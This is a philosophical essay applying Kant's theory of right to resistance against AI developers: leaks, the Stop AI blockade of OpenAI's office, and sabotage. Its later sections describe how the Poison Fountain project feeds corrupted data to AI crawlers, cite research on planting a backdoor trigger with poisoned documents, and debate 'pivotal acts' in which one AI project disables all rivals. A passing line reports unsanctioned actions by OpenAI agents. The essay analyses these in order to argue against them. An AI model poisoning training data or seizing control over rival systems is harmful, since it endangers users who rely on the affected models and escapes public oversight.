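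Kant disapproves of such methods even in war, where no judge has authority over both sides. *Toward Perpetual Peace* says that states at war must not incite treason in each other's territory, and it condemns the use of spies because spying exploits other people's dishonour (8:346–347). Such practices, he argues, destroy the trust that a later peace would need. Two American developers can go to court, so they have even less excuse. They will also need to trust each other if they are to agree on common limits.

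A good motive doesn't justify the careful developer's plan to pay for its rival's test results, because the plan would make the developer its rival's inspector, a job that Kant gives to the state. The plan would also have to stay secret, because the rival would lock up its files as soon as it found out.

The careful developer may lawfully hire the engineer if she leaves her employer's secrets behind, and it may remind the whole industry how to reach the attorney general. If it receives documents it didn't ask for, it should pass any evidence of a wrong to the authorities without studying the rest. The same distinction applies to the Saudi venture. Trying to recruit an engineer wrongs nobody, but paying him to record his employer's executives would be a wrong, and a prosecutor would have to prove that anyone had paid him to do it.

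### If nobody tells, nobody can enforce

The best objection to all this is practical. The state can't act on what it doesn't know, and a developer decides most of what the state learns about its work. If staff may not leak, the rule that only the state may enforce rights could protect the developers that are best at hiding things.

The Hugging Face case supports the objection. Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from twenty House Democrats that Constantin describes. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers cited The New York Times for these warnings, which OpenAI didn't mention when it answered questions from Representative Greg Casar on 31 August. Senator Blumenthal also drew on news reports when he wrote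 to OpenAI that it may have limited the independent audit of the incident (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026).

But the objection concerns authorities' need for information, and Kant's principles allow staff to give it to them directly, whatever they have signed. The two employees could have taken their warning to the attorney general if they reasonably believed it revealed a qualifying danger or a breach of the law. Authorities also have sources besides staff. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI at about the time of the firings, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation, as Nolan reports. Outside testers found further incidents, including two unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's agents that the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed. Representative Casar's office listed these incidents in an earlier letter.

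This doesn't fully answer the objection. A subpoena is of little use unless an official knows roughly what to ask for, and a right to report does little good if staff are too frightened to use it. Korbak and his colleagues write that their dismissals left former colleagues "afraid to speak". Even if OpenAI had good reasons it can't publish, firing three safety staff without explaining which rule they broke was likely to have that effect.

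A legislature can fix some of this without licensing every leak. It could protect all of a developer's employees, not only those who handle safety incidents, and pay for their lawyers. It could also let staff safely tell approved outside testers, on condition that the testers keep trade secrets and pass evidence of wrongs to the state. Bullock would probably object to protecting disclosures to private groups. His objection is weaker if the testers and their duties are set by law, because an employee who spoke to one would be using a channel the public had created.

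## The blockade of OpenAI's office and the plea of necessity

Locking a company's doors involves force, unlike leaking a document. On Saturday 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a small San Francisco Bay Area group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on AI development, chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters shut and sat down in front of them. One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who had spent 40 years at City College of San Francisco. She is believed to be the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI.

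Kaufmyn and her allies have defended the blockade as necessity, as self-defence and as civil disobedience. Kant's theory answers each of these pleas differently.

### What happened at the doors

The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) gives the prosecutors' version. OpenAI called 911, and the officers who came told the protesters that they were on private property but could go on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

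The offices were closed that day, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. Kaufmyn and her two co-defendants openly admitted what they had done and said they wanted a trial to draw attention to their cause. A member of their defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a theatre, but a judge later quashed it.

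Kaufmyn was the first of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. On 9 June 2026 the San Francisco District Attorney announced that a jury had convicted her of four misdemeanours:

- interfering with a business;
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business;
- unlawful assembly;
- refusing to disperse.

Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She began her term on 14 August, according to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026).

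Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, told reporters that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the business-interference count "because of first amendment issues". Some later coverage, including Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, still listed that count. If Mishaan is right, three convictions remain.

Kant's principles could support dropping that count while keeping the trespass charge. OpenAI may lose some business when a crowd chants on the pavement, but the crowd takes nothing that belongs to the company. Protesters who chain the door handles do take something that belongs to it, even if nobody wants to come in that day.

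### Whether the jury could consider necessity

The necessity defence excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Mishaan planned to use it, but the court hadn't yet allowed it when Kaufmyn first appeared for trial, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

The jury does appear to have considered necessity. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had also appeared for Elon Musk, testified as an expert witness for Kaufmyn. The dangers of AI have little bearing on whether someone sat in front of a door, so his testimony makes most sense as support for necessity. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report, also says the jurors weren't persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law.

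That isn't conclusive, because a judge can hear an expert and then decide that the evidence is too weak to put the defence to the jury. The prosecutors didn't mention necessity in their announcement, and the jury could have convicted whether or not the judge let it consider the defence.

California courts sometimes bar defendants from arguing necessity to the jury. According to KQED, a court did this to an animal-rights activist named Rosenberg, who was charged over a protest against a poultry company.

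### Applying California's test

California's standard jury instruction on necessity puts the burden of proof on the defendant. She must show it is more likely than not that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, and didn't create a greater danger than the one she avoided. She must also show that she reasonably believed her act was necessary and that she didn't substantially contribute to the emergency.

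The emergency is hard to establish. Kaufmyn's co-defendant Guido Reichstadter spoke of "an imminent threat to our lives" as he put the chain on. Nine months later, Kaufmyn said there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. Even if she was right, a danger one to three years away isn't an emergency in the usual sense.

A Minnesota case shows what judges normally have in mind. Police ticketed three volunteers who had used their cars to protect a protest in Minneapolis. Unicorn Riot's *Car Marshals Protecting Pro-Palestine Protest Acquitted in Minnesota Court* reports that Judge Bev Benson acquitted them, finding that they had no legal alternative and that there was "a direct, causal connection" between breaking the law and preventing the harm. The people they were protecting were right there in the street. The volunteers may also have had an easier burden, since the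 *Court Trial Order* (2025) records their lawyers arguing that the state had failed to overcome the necessity defence.

The police offered Kaufmyn a legal alternative, which was to protest on the pavement a few feet away. She could also have lobbied or gone to court, as Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits did in November 2026 when they asked a judge for much of what Stop AI wants. She could answer that protesting on the pavement wouldn't have stopped OpenAI, that lawsuits like that one may well fail, and that a legal alternative defeats a plea of necessity only if it is adequate.

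Courts have been unsympathetic to that answer. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters had disrupted an Arizona tax office over American aid to El Salvador. A federal appeals court rejected their necessity defence, partly because people can always petition Congress, even if Congress is unlikely to listen. The decision doesn't bind a California court trying a state crime, but its reasoning fits this case fairly well. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers, told Democracy Now! that most people he talks to in Congress hadn't heard about the danger of superintelligence and are often very concerned. If he is right, the protesters at OpenAI had hardly exhausted their lawful options.

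To judge whether the trespass was proportionate, we should compare it with whatever it did to reduce the danger. Proportion looks like Kaufmyn's best point because a padlock on a closed office is trivial beside the death of everyone, but the padlock didn't prevent anyone's death. OpenAI could train models on computers elsewhere while its front door was locked, and the police soon cut the chain.

The argument that cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives in expectation would excuse nearly any crime by anyone who hoped it might help.

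Kaufmyn's fear was sincere, and it is hard to call unreasonable when company leaders share some of it. But she also had to reasonably believe that chaining the doors was necessary to prevent the catastrophe, which is much harder to show.

Jurors are sometimes more generous than the legal test suggests. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had painted a slogan on the chimney of a coal power station, after the climate scientist James Hansen testified for them. English law excused damage done to protect other property, and the jury evidently accepted that coal smoke threatened such property. Kaufmyn said she was surprised that Russell's testimony hadn't persuaded her own jury.

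### Kant's shipwrecked man

Kant discusses necessity just after his case of the servant whose wages had lost their value (6:235–236). In his example, a man has saved himself from a shipwreck by holding on to a plank. Another man, who is about to drown, pushes him off and takes it.

Kant says the push is wrong because the man on the plank hadn't attacked anybody. But he thinks no criminal law could usefully punish it. A court can threaten at most a later execution, and only if it convicts. Drowning is certain and immediate, so the threat can't deter anyone in that position. The push is therefore unpunishable but not blameless, and Kant complains that jurists confuse the two.

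Kant won't go further because a right is an entitlement to compel others. If the drowning man had a right to the plank, the man holding it would have a duty to let go. But that man has done nothing to acquire such a duty. In a footnote to the essay on theory and practice (8:300), Kant adds that people have a duty to preserve their own lives only if they can do so without committing a crime.

The same reasoning applies to the blockade. If Kaufmyn had a right to chain the doors, OpenAI had a duty to leave them chained, and the officers wronged her by cutting the chain. If she had only an excuse, the officers acted properly, though a court might still have released her without punishment.

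Stop AI has claimed more than an excuse. In a notice for an earlier trial over blockades in 2024, it wrote that under the necessity defence its members' actions "were justified" because OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone. In *People v. Heath* (1989), a California court described the defence more as Kant would, as a public policy decision not to punish someone despite proof of the crime.

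Kant probably wouldn't give Kaufmyn even the excuse. The drowning man saves his own life by pushing the other man off the plank, whereas Kaufmyn saved nobody's by staying in front of the door. She might say that no jail term could deter a person who expects everyone to die within three years. But she would have lost no protection from AI by moving to the pavement, so the threat of a penalty could reasonably have changed her mind. Excusing her for fear alone would also mean that the law couldn't punish anyone who was frightened enough.

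*Ploof v. Putnam* (1908) is a better counterexample to Kant than anything in the blockade. A family tied their boat to a stranger's dock during a storm, and the owner's servant untied it. Vermont's Supreme Court let the family sue. The ruling looks very much like recognition of a right to use someone else's property out of necessity, with a duty on the owner not to interfere.

A Kantian can accept the result if public law grants the permission to everybody on the same terms. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), Minnesota's Supreme Court held that a dock's owner was still entitled to compensation from a shipowner whose ship had stayed tied to the dock in a storm and damaged it. On this view the law may create a right to act in an emergency, but the emergency alone does not, and a court has to decide whether a particular defendant met the law's conditions.

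### A gun to everyone's head

Stop AI doesn't see OpenAI as an innocent bystander like the man on the plank. At a press conference before Kaufmyn's hearing, David Krueger said that the AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Krueger teaches at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a nonprofit that educates the public about AI's risks, according to Democracy Now!. He was calling for non-violent action, but his image suggests a stronger plea than necessity, because Kant allows people to use force against an attacker.

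Developers can't dismiss the comparison just because they mean no harm. Suppose a woman wakes to find a man holding a revolver to her head because he is curious whether it will fire. The revolver has a hundred chambers and one bullet. She may knock it away without asking about his intentions or waiting for a better estimate of the odds, because imposing even a 1% chance of death can be an attack.

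Krueger's comparison with knocking a gun out of someone's hand doesn't fit, because on the day of the blockade nobody could point to a particular OpenAI model that was about to kill people. The fear was about models the company might build later, with safeguards that might or might not work. A workshop designing a dangerous weapon is a closer comparison. The state may have good reason to close the workshop, but a neighbour who padlocks its front door at the weekend isn't stopping an immediate attack.

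California law allows self-defence only against imminent danger. Under the state's standard jury instruction, belief in future harm isn't enough, "no matter how great or how likely the harm is believed to be". In *In re Christian S.* (1994), the California Supreme Court described an imminent danger as one that must be dealt with instantly.

The protesters can reasonably reply that the imminence requirement is meant to make people wait while there is still time for a better option. If a future system could escape human control, the last chance to stop it might come months before anyone died. The Model Penal Code allows for such cases by requiring that force be immediately necessary rather than that the attack be imminent. By that test, a prisoner whose captor plans to kill him next week might be allowed to fight back today if today is his only opportunity.

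But the reply requires some reason to think that 22 February 2025 was the last chance, or near it. Reichstadter compared the companies to people pushing everyone towards a cliff, and said that "no one knows how close that edge is". That uncertainty is a reason for legislators to act early, but it doesn't show that a private person had to use force on that particular Saturday, because it applies equally to any other day.

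Kaufmyn could say she was defending herself, since she would die in an extinction too. This matters because Kant's innate right doesn't by itself allow her to defend strangers. But the plea still fails, because everyone else could say the same, and 8 billion people would each decide when force was necessary.

Someone who sees a gun at another person's head should normally call the police, but the police were already at OpenAI's doors. A protester could object that the police had come to protect the gunman. If officers stood by and watched a stabbing, the victim could surely fight back, so the presence of police doesn't always end the right to self-defence.

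The objection is right about the stabbing, where nobody doubts there is an attack. But Stop AI and OpenAI dispute whether training a model counts as an attack, so that question is for a court. The officers didn't try to answer it, and they left the protesters free to make their accusation from the pavement.

The self-defence plea also permits much more than Stop AI wants. Kant treats moderation in self-defence as a matter of ethics, so if developers really were attackers, he would let their victims do far worse than lock a door. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of attacking Altman's home. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) reports that he had a manifesto warning of humanity's extinction by AI. Stop AI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The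 group was right to condemn it, but the self-defence plea gives it little reason to stop at locking doors.

### Civil disobedience as an appeal to the public

Before the chain went on, another Stop AI founder used a bullhorn to invite the crowd to join "this act of civil disobedience". Someone who defends the blockade as civil disobedience doesn't deny that the protesters broke the law. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change the law or the government's policies. In his account, people who practise it address the majority's sense of justice and show respect for law in general by accepting the penalty.

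Kaufmyn fits this description well because she acted openly, hurt nobody, stood trial and said she was willing to accept the consequences. Reichstadter is a harder case because police arrested him again in December 2025 for allegedly returning to OpenAI's premises after a judge had barred him. A protester who trespasses and then goes to court still accepts a judge's authority over the dispute, but defying the judge's order comes closer to rejecting that authority.

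Kant leaves little room for this. In the essay on theory and practice he forbids all resistance to the supreme legislative power, even if the ruler has violated the original contract (8:299). He argues that if the people could lawfully resist, somebody would have to judge between them and the ruler, and the people would be judging their own case (6:320). He does allow a person to refuse an order that conflicts with inner morality (6:371). An OpenAI engineer who thought it wrong to train a certain model could therefore refuse and lose her job. But this exception doesn't cover Kaufmyn, because the police had asked her to move and nobody had ordered her to do anything wrong.

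Kant was thinking mostly of people who try to overthrow or coerce a government, which Stop AI was hardly attempting. Christine Korsgaard argues in *Taking the Law into Our Own Hands* (1997) that even on Kant's view a good person may sometimes join a revolution, but cannot claim a right to do so. The same argument could be made for a blockade, but it wouldn't help Kaufmyn in court or oblige OpenAI to tolerate the chain.

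Kant does protect the appeal itself. The speeches, the press conferences, Russell's testimony and Kaufmyn's jail interview with Democracy Now! fall under the freedom of the pen or its modern equivalents. The chain was the only use of force, and the appeal could have gone ahead without it.

Lawful protest alone might not have reached many people. When Stop AI held a lawful press conference before the trial, about 20 members came, and Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that showed up after getting the group's press release. After Kaufmyn went to jail, her name appeared in newspapers on several continents. Reichstadter says the blockades drew attention around the world, and he is probably right. Holdo (2026) writes sympathetically about Kaufmyn's case in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* and reports that many people think she did what all citizens should be doing.

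A real drawback of Kant's position is that protesters who stay on the pavement may be easy to ignore. But freedom of speech doesn't include a right to an audience, and people on any side could use a blockade to get one. Someone who believes that slowing AI will delay cures and cause millions of deaths could chain the doors of an AI safety group for the same publicity. Kaufmyn's willingness to go to jail deserves respect, but it didn't give her permission to block the office, just as a driver's willingness to pay the fine doesn't give him permission to speed.

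Holdo also quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who found it farcical that a 69-year-old woman goes to jail for a peaceful protest while AI executives who say their products may cause human extinction don't. This uncomfortable contrast supports investigating the executives, or passing a statute that makes what they are doing a crime, but it doesn't show that the jury was wrong about the trespass. Leahy wants such a statute, and compares building a superintelligence to building a nuclear bomb, which private companies already may not do.

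### From OpenAI's doors to City Hall

Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that she and her fellow organisers had begun to turn from AI executives to legislators before the court ordered her to keep away from OpenAI. They had already demonstrated outside San Francisco's City Hall, because the officials inside were "the ones that need to stop those companies". Kant would agree that this is a job for public officials, but the city's officials have little power to do it, because SB 53 overrides local rules made since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The city's supervisors could still press the state legislature for a stricter law. Kaufmyn hopes to win over all of them, especially the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, whom she met years ago at City College.

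## Sabotage of rival projects: data poisoning and plans to shut others down

Kaufmyn chained a door in front of cameras and did not damage any AI model. Sabotage targets the model itself and usually depends on secrecy. In January 2026 The Register, a technology news site, reported on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to feed corrupted data to AI companies. AI safety researchers have also argued for years about a more drastic plan, in which the first company to build a powerful enough AI uses it to shut down everyone else's.

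Kant forbids both, but so do people who have never read him, and some of their reasons would disappear if sabotage worked well enough.

### What Poison Fountain does

AI companies collect much of their training data with crawlers, programs that visit and copy web pages. A website owner who joins Poison Fountain sets up her site to send AI crawlers the project's text and code, which read normally but contain deliberate mistakes.

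According to Futurism, The Register's source said the project's members work for major American AI companies. Their website says they want to "inflict damage" on machine intelligence because they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that it threatens the human species. A reader in atomic128's *Poison Fountain*, a forum thread from the same month, quotes the members' appeal to visitors to "assist the war effort" by passing the material on.

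Their complaint about regulation is that AI has already spread too widely for regulation alone to work, not that regulation is slow. The source told The Register that "what's left is weapons" when California's SB 53 had been in force for less than two weeks.

For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 322 documents from the service by hand and found at least one error, such as an invented fact or broken logic, in 219 of them (68%). A public set of code filters let through 93.6% of the code from the service, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies several training datasets, stored 14 documents from the service in the first half of 2026.

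Fourteen documents are very few in an archive of billions of pages. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the material, so they can't say whether it does any damage. They cite earlier research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. But that attack trained a model to misbehave when its input contained one chosen phrase, whereas Poison Fountain scatters its errors. Readers in the forum thread added that the large companies have teams that clean data.

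### Keeping a crawler out

Some resistance to AI companies consists only of withholding data from them. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a proposal by Northwestern University researchers that distinguished "data strikes", in which people withhold or delete their data, from data poisoning, in which they contribute meaningless or harmful data. Kant's theory supports that distinction. Nobody has a right to copy a website whose owner doesn't want it copied, so an owner who blocks a crawler takes nothing from the company that sent it. Zhang and colleagues note that more than a million customers of Cloudflare, an internet security company, had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025.

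A "tarpit" goes a little further by leading crawlers into an endless maze of generated pages. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a crawler finished an ordinary site after 395 requests. In the maze, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when they stopped it at 1,500 requests. This wastes the company's money, but the crawler is on the owner's site and the company can withdraw it at any time. Similarly, a landowner may plant a hedge maze, and he does not wrong visitors who choose to spend a week in it.

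Nightshade, a tool for artists, is harder to classify. It changes a picture of a cat so that people still see a cat but an AI model detects the features of a dog. A model trained on enough of these pictures will produce dogs when users ask for cats. Communications of the ACM reports that Nightshade's creator, computer scientist Ben Zhao, sees it as a more aggressive form of copyright protection, meant to make training on unlicensed pictures too risky.

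In the artist's favour, she changes only her own work, and the tool does no harm to a company that leaves her pictures alone. She can also tell everyone that she uses it, and it will still deter companies from taking her work. Poison Fountain, by contrast, is meant to do damage, and it works better the less a company knows about which pages are poisoned.

### Damaging someone else's model

A website owner who puts poisoned data on her own site may not wrong the developer that trains on it. The developer crawled the site uninvited. Kant also holds that an untruth doesn't wrong people who are free to disbelieve it. The owner could say that she published nonsense on her own page and the developer chose to train on it.

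That defence works for most of the nonsense on the internet. People can poison data just by making jokes on Reddit, as researchers at Monash University in Australia note in an article reprinted by Stuff (2026). But people who joke there are talking to other people, and no AI company has a right to an internet without jokes.

This reasoning works less well for Poison Fountain. The site's owner shows human visitors the real page and gives the crawler a different one, which looks sound but is designed to damage any model trained on it. This is less like lying than like putting sugar in petrol and leaving the can for a thief to find, because if the poisoning succeeds, nobody at the company ever gets to decide whether to believe the page.

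Courts have been hard on owners who set traps. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Iowa's Supreme Court upheld damages for a man who had broken into an empty farmhouse to steal old bottles and jars, because the owners had rigged a shotgun to fire at whoever opened the bedroom door. Their right to keep him out did not entitle them to maim him. Spoiling a model is less serious than shattering a leg, and a judge might have little sympathy for a company that ignored an owner's clear request to stay away. So poisoning probably wrongs the developer, though less plainly than a break-in would.

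The verdict is clearer if the members do work for AI companies. An engineer who slipped corrupted data into her employer's training run would be damaging property the company had entrusted to her. If she helped damage a competitor's model instead, she would be doing what Kant forbids a careful developer to do to a reckless one.

Poisoned data reaches careful and reckless developers alike, because any crawler can collect it. The largest companies are best able to filter it out, and one forum reader worried that poisoning would entrench the existing oligopoly.

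### Counting the users

The people who use a poisoned model have done nothing to the poisoners. In December, the Chinese news site DoNews relayed a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). In July, OpenAI had reported more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

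The latest figure, about 15% of humanity, is the share of people who would be exposed if ChatGPT were poisoned, not the share harmed. Poison Fountain is not known to have harmed anyone. But if poison spoiled one answer in a million and each user asked ten questions a week, there would be 12,000 spoiled answers every week. Most would be trivial, such as a wrong date in a school essay, but a few might be more serious.

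A different group has already misled people who were only looking something up. In June, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI results included the false claim that President Trump had died of rabies caught from his vice president. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes this partly to the AI's own error and partly to activists on a Reddit forum who invent stories for AI models to pick up. The error embarrassed DuckDuckGo, even though its tool runs on models built by other companies.

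By Kant's test, a false answer usually harms people without wronging them, because they have no right to a truthful search engine, but an injury does wrong them. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that security researchers worry most about the systems that hospitals, banks and government agencies use, which often learn from narrower data with fewer checks. If a poisoned AI medical assistant recommends a fatal dose and a patient dies, the poisoner has knowingly risked that patient's life, which is the same kind of recklessness that poisoners accuse AI companies of.

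When a forum reader asked what would happen if someone took medical advice from a poisoned model and died, a defender of the poisoning answered that relying on such advice was already unsafe. That may well be true, but it doesn't entitle anybody to make it less safe. Another defender argued that every month in which AI gets worse is a month gained for "a real action" against it. That does offer a reason for poisoning, but the people who would be harmed to gain the month haven't agreed to it.

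The researchers from Monash concede that users trust AI too much and that poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. They still think it could sometimes count as civil disobedience, and compare it with older sabotage by workers, including hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls. They seem to overlook a weakness in this comparison, which is that the salt ended up in the guests' coffee. Poison Fountain also fits Rawls's account of civil disobedience badly. Its members are anonymous, so they can't accept a penalty, and hiding errors in computer code does little to appeal to the public's sense of justice.

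### Critch's case against pivotal acts

A "pivotal act", in the sense that matters here, is one AI project's use of its own AI to shut down all other projects by force. In 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wrote that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured one, and many more who joked about it in a way that was hard to read. He set out their argument like this:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully with human values.
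2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the danger in step 1. He also accepts step 2, but would change what the group allows to what "the world" allows. His reply rests mostly on this change, because step 3 follows only if the group has to do everything itself. He argues that long before a company has an AGI, it will probably have built other things that surprise people. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

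He thinks humanity should have some means of disabling computers in an emergency, for instance if an AGI escapes onto the internet, and he doesn't object to hardware-destroying tools as such. He objects to AI developers being the ones who plan to build and use them, because, as he puts it, "it matters who does things".

Much of his case concerns the harm that the intention does before anyone acts on it. A company that plans to attack its rivals has to hire people who can tolerate the plan. They will distrust outsiders and, as the company grows, one another. If they ever get the power they have been waiting for, they will feel pressed to use it quickly. Meanwhile, employees leave and talk, so the rivals find out. The rivals then fear for their property and perhaps their safety, so they race harder and take more risks. This could raise the chance of the kind of catastrophe the plan was meant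 to prevent.

Critch counts more things as force than Kant would. His list includes hacking, physical sabotage, threats, and AI-written mass media campaigns to shut down competitors by legal means. Kant would not object to such a campaign if it only persuaded voters and legislators, however many articles the AI wrote.

### The reply that acting alone is likelier to work

Several people who replied to Critch thought he had left out the comparison that mattered. One pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments had plenty of frightening demonstrations and ideas for regulation, but the world still hadn't banned the research. This person asked why a frightening demonstration of AI would do better.

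The same commenter granted that planning a pivotal act would cause the troubles Critch described. But he thought a project acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than one that waited for the major governments to agree, even after allowing for how others would react. If he is right, the drawbacks Critch listed seem worth accepting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that ought to be far easier.

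Critch answered that his critics were judging the act without considering what leads up to it. He argued that nobody can build an organisation capable of it without intending it for years, and that the intention does harm during those years. He told Yudkowsky that giving up on getting mainstream institutions to cooperate wasn't productive. Neither answer gives the estimates of the two chances that the critics had asked for. About a year later, the commenter who had raised gain-of-function research conceded that he should lose some credit for his prediction, since governments had moved slightly closer to stopping dangerous AI work.

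Another commenter asked what the victorious project would do next. If it destroyed the world's advanced chips, every government would treat it as an enemy and the factories would start making more. To keep the factories closed, it would have to be able to defeat every army on Earth or take over the governments. Whoever performed a pivotal act would therefore have to keep ruling everyone. That is a practical difficulty for the plan, and it is also what Kant thinks is wrong with it, because one private party's will would have become law for 8 billion people who had no part in making it.

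Supporters can reply that people would be grateful. One compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses, and thought that anyone who could do this obviously should. Official approval would take at least a decade, and a great many people would die in the meantime.

The example is a good one because the benefit is so large and there is no harm. It is still the same kind of act as the balloon on the sleeping man's toe, on a global scale, and for Kant the benefit wouldn't make it rightful. Many readers will find that hard to accept when the alternative is millions of deaths, and they may fairly count it against him.

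### If sabotage were sure to work

Suppose a developer could disable every rival's computers at once, with no injuries, no chance of failure, and no leak beforehand. Critch's stated reasons would then be much weaker, because nobody would race out of fear of a plan they had never heard of, and nothing could go wrong when the developer carried it out. He might still insist that it matters who does things, but he supports that claim mainly by pointing to risk and fear, which are absent here.

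Kant's verdict on the developer wouldn't change even if the shutdown went cleanly. He rejected private enforcement because private enforcers lack authority over their equals, and success doesn't give them that authority. The three defects of the state of nature would also remain.

This makes Kant's position firmer than Critch's and also more frightening, since it seems to forbid even an act that would certainly save everyone. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he defends the old saying that justice should be done though the world perish, but he softens it so that only the world's rogues perish (8:378). He was confident that doing right would not destroy the world, but his confidence isn't an argument, and AI safety researchers are discussing a case in which doing right might destroy it.

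An attack by the rival could change Kant's verdict. In the discussion of Critch's essay, somebody imagined that the first AGI warns its makers of a second, badly aligned project one day behind, which they could stop with a cyberattack that did nothing else. A day is long enough to call the authorities. But if the second system were already loose and minutes from killing people, the first developer's staff would be among its targets, and Kant lets people defend their own bodies. They would have to prove their case in court afterwards, and their AI's warning would be weak evidence, particularly since the AI stood to gain.

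So what matters to Kant is certainty about the attack, not about the remedy. Supporters of pivotal acts mostly claim to be certain about the remedy. In step 2 of their argument, they claim that some project will probably do something fatal eventually, but they don't identify an attack by anyone in particular.

### When other people have already broken the rule

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who often writes about AI, looked for a principle between Critch's and Kant's in *What Deontological Bars?* (2026). A deontological bar is a rule that people shouldn't break even for good results. His example is the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Most people who expect an assassination to turn out well are wrong. Even the rare brilliant forecaster should obey the rule, because far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than actually are, and only a rule that binds all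 of them is stable.

He begins with the idea from Kant's ethics that people should act as if everyone were going to follow their example. He thinks it fails for Ukraine, because wars would end if every country abolished its army, but Ukraine would be ruined if it did so alone. So he adds an exception for cases where the norm has broken down. People shouldn't do what would be bad if everybody did it, unless the breakdown means they would be cooperating "while your enemy plays defect".

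The exception is narrow. Alexander says it wouldn't let him spread falsehoods on his blog for a good cause, even though plenty of other bloggers do, because their falsehoods aren't aimed at him and don't doom him to lose. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't excuse Poison Fountain, because the rubbish that already filled the internet wasn't an attack on the project's members.

The exception doesn't seem to let a careful developer sabotage a reckless rival. The developer could argue that it is cooperating while the rival defects, because it holds back for safety and the rival doesn't. But the rival has broken the norm against reckless training, so at most the exception would let the careful developer train recklessly too, which would defeat the developer's purpose. Companies still seem to follow the norm against wrecking competitors' computers, since the break-ins of 2026 were not attempts by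 one company to ruin another, and a developer that sabotaged a rival would be the first to break it.

A rival that does attack first is a harder case for Alexander. His test then appears to permit an attack in return, but he admits that he can't say how much someone must be losing before it does. He considers a blogger who loses 10% of his subscribers to less honest competitors, decides that this isn't enough, and wonders whether any percentage would be.

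Kant can explain why the number is so hard to find. He agrees that nobody has to accept one-sided terms from people who offer no assurance in return. This is roughly Ukraine's position, because no court can make Russia keep its side, so Alexander's exception is a reasonable rule for countries. (Kant himself wanted standing armies abolished only "in time", and listed that among the reforms that states may postpone.) The exception is a bad rule for competitors under the same law, such as two companies in California, because a court is there to provide the assurance that the exception lets people provide for themselves. There is therefore no level of loss at which a company may start hacking back.

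Alexander admits that his rule might let someone take a job as a concentration camp guard on the ground that he would be slightly less brutal than the usual guard. Any rule that makes a person's duties depend on how badly others already behave has this problem. Kant's rule avoids it because a prisoner keeps the same rights no matter how many people violate them.

### Locke's private right to punish

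Critch and Alexander both end up opposing sabotage. The philosophical tradition that best supports sabotage goes back to John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke held that in a state of nature everyone may punish anyone who breaks the law of nature, even if the victim is a stranger. He knew readers would find this a "very strange doctrine", so he defended it with a case they already accepted. England punishes foreigners for crimes they commit there, though they never consented to English law. Locke argued that English legislators have no more authority over these foreigners than anyone else does, so if England may punish them, everyone must have the right to punish.

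A. John Simmons defended this right in *Locke and the Right to Punish* (1991). In his account, people who violate others' rights forfeit some of their own, so punishing them within limits doesn't wrong them. He argues that governments punish rightfully only because individuals first had the right to punish and transferred it to them. Simmons's Kantian opponents, who deny that individuals ever had this right, must explain how people without it could create it by setting up a government.

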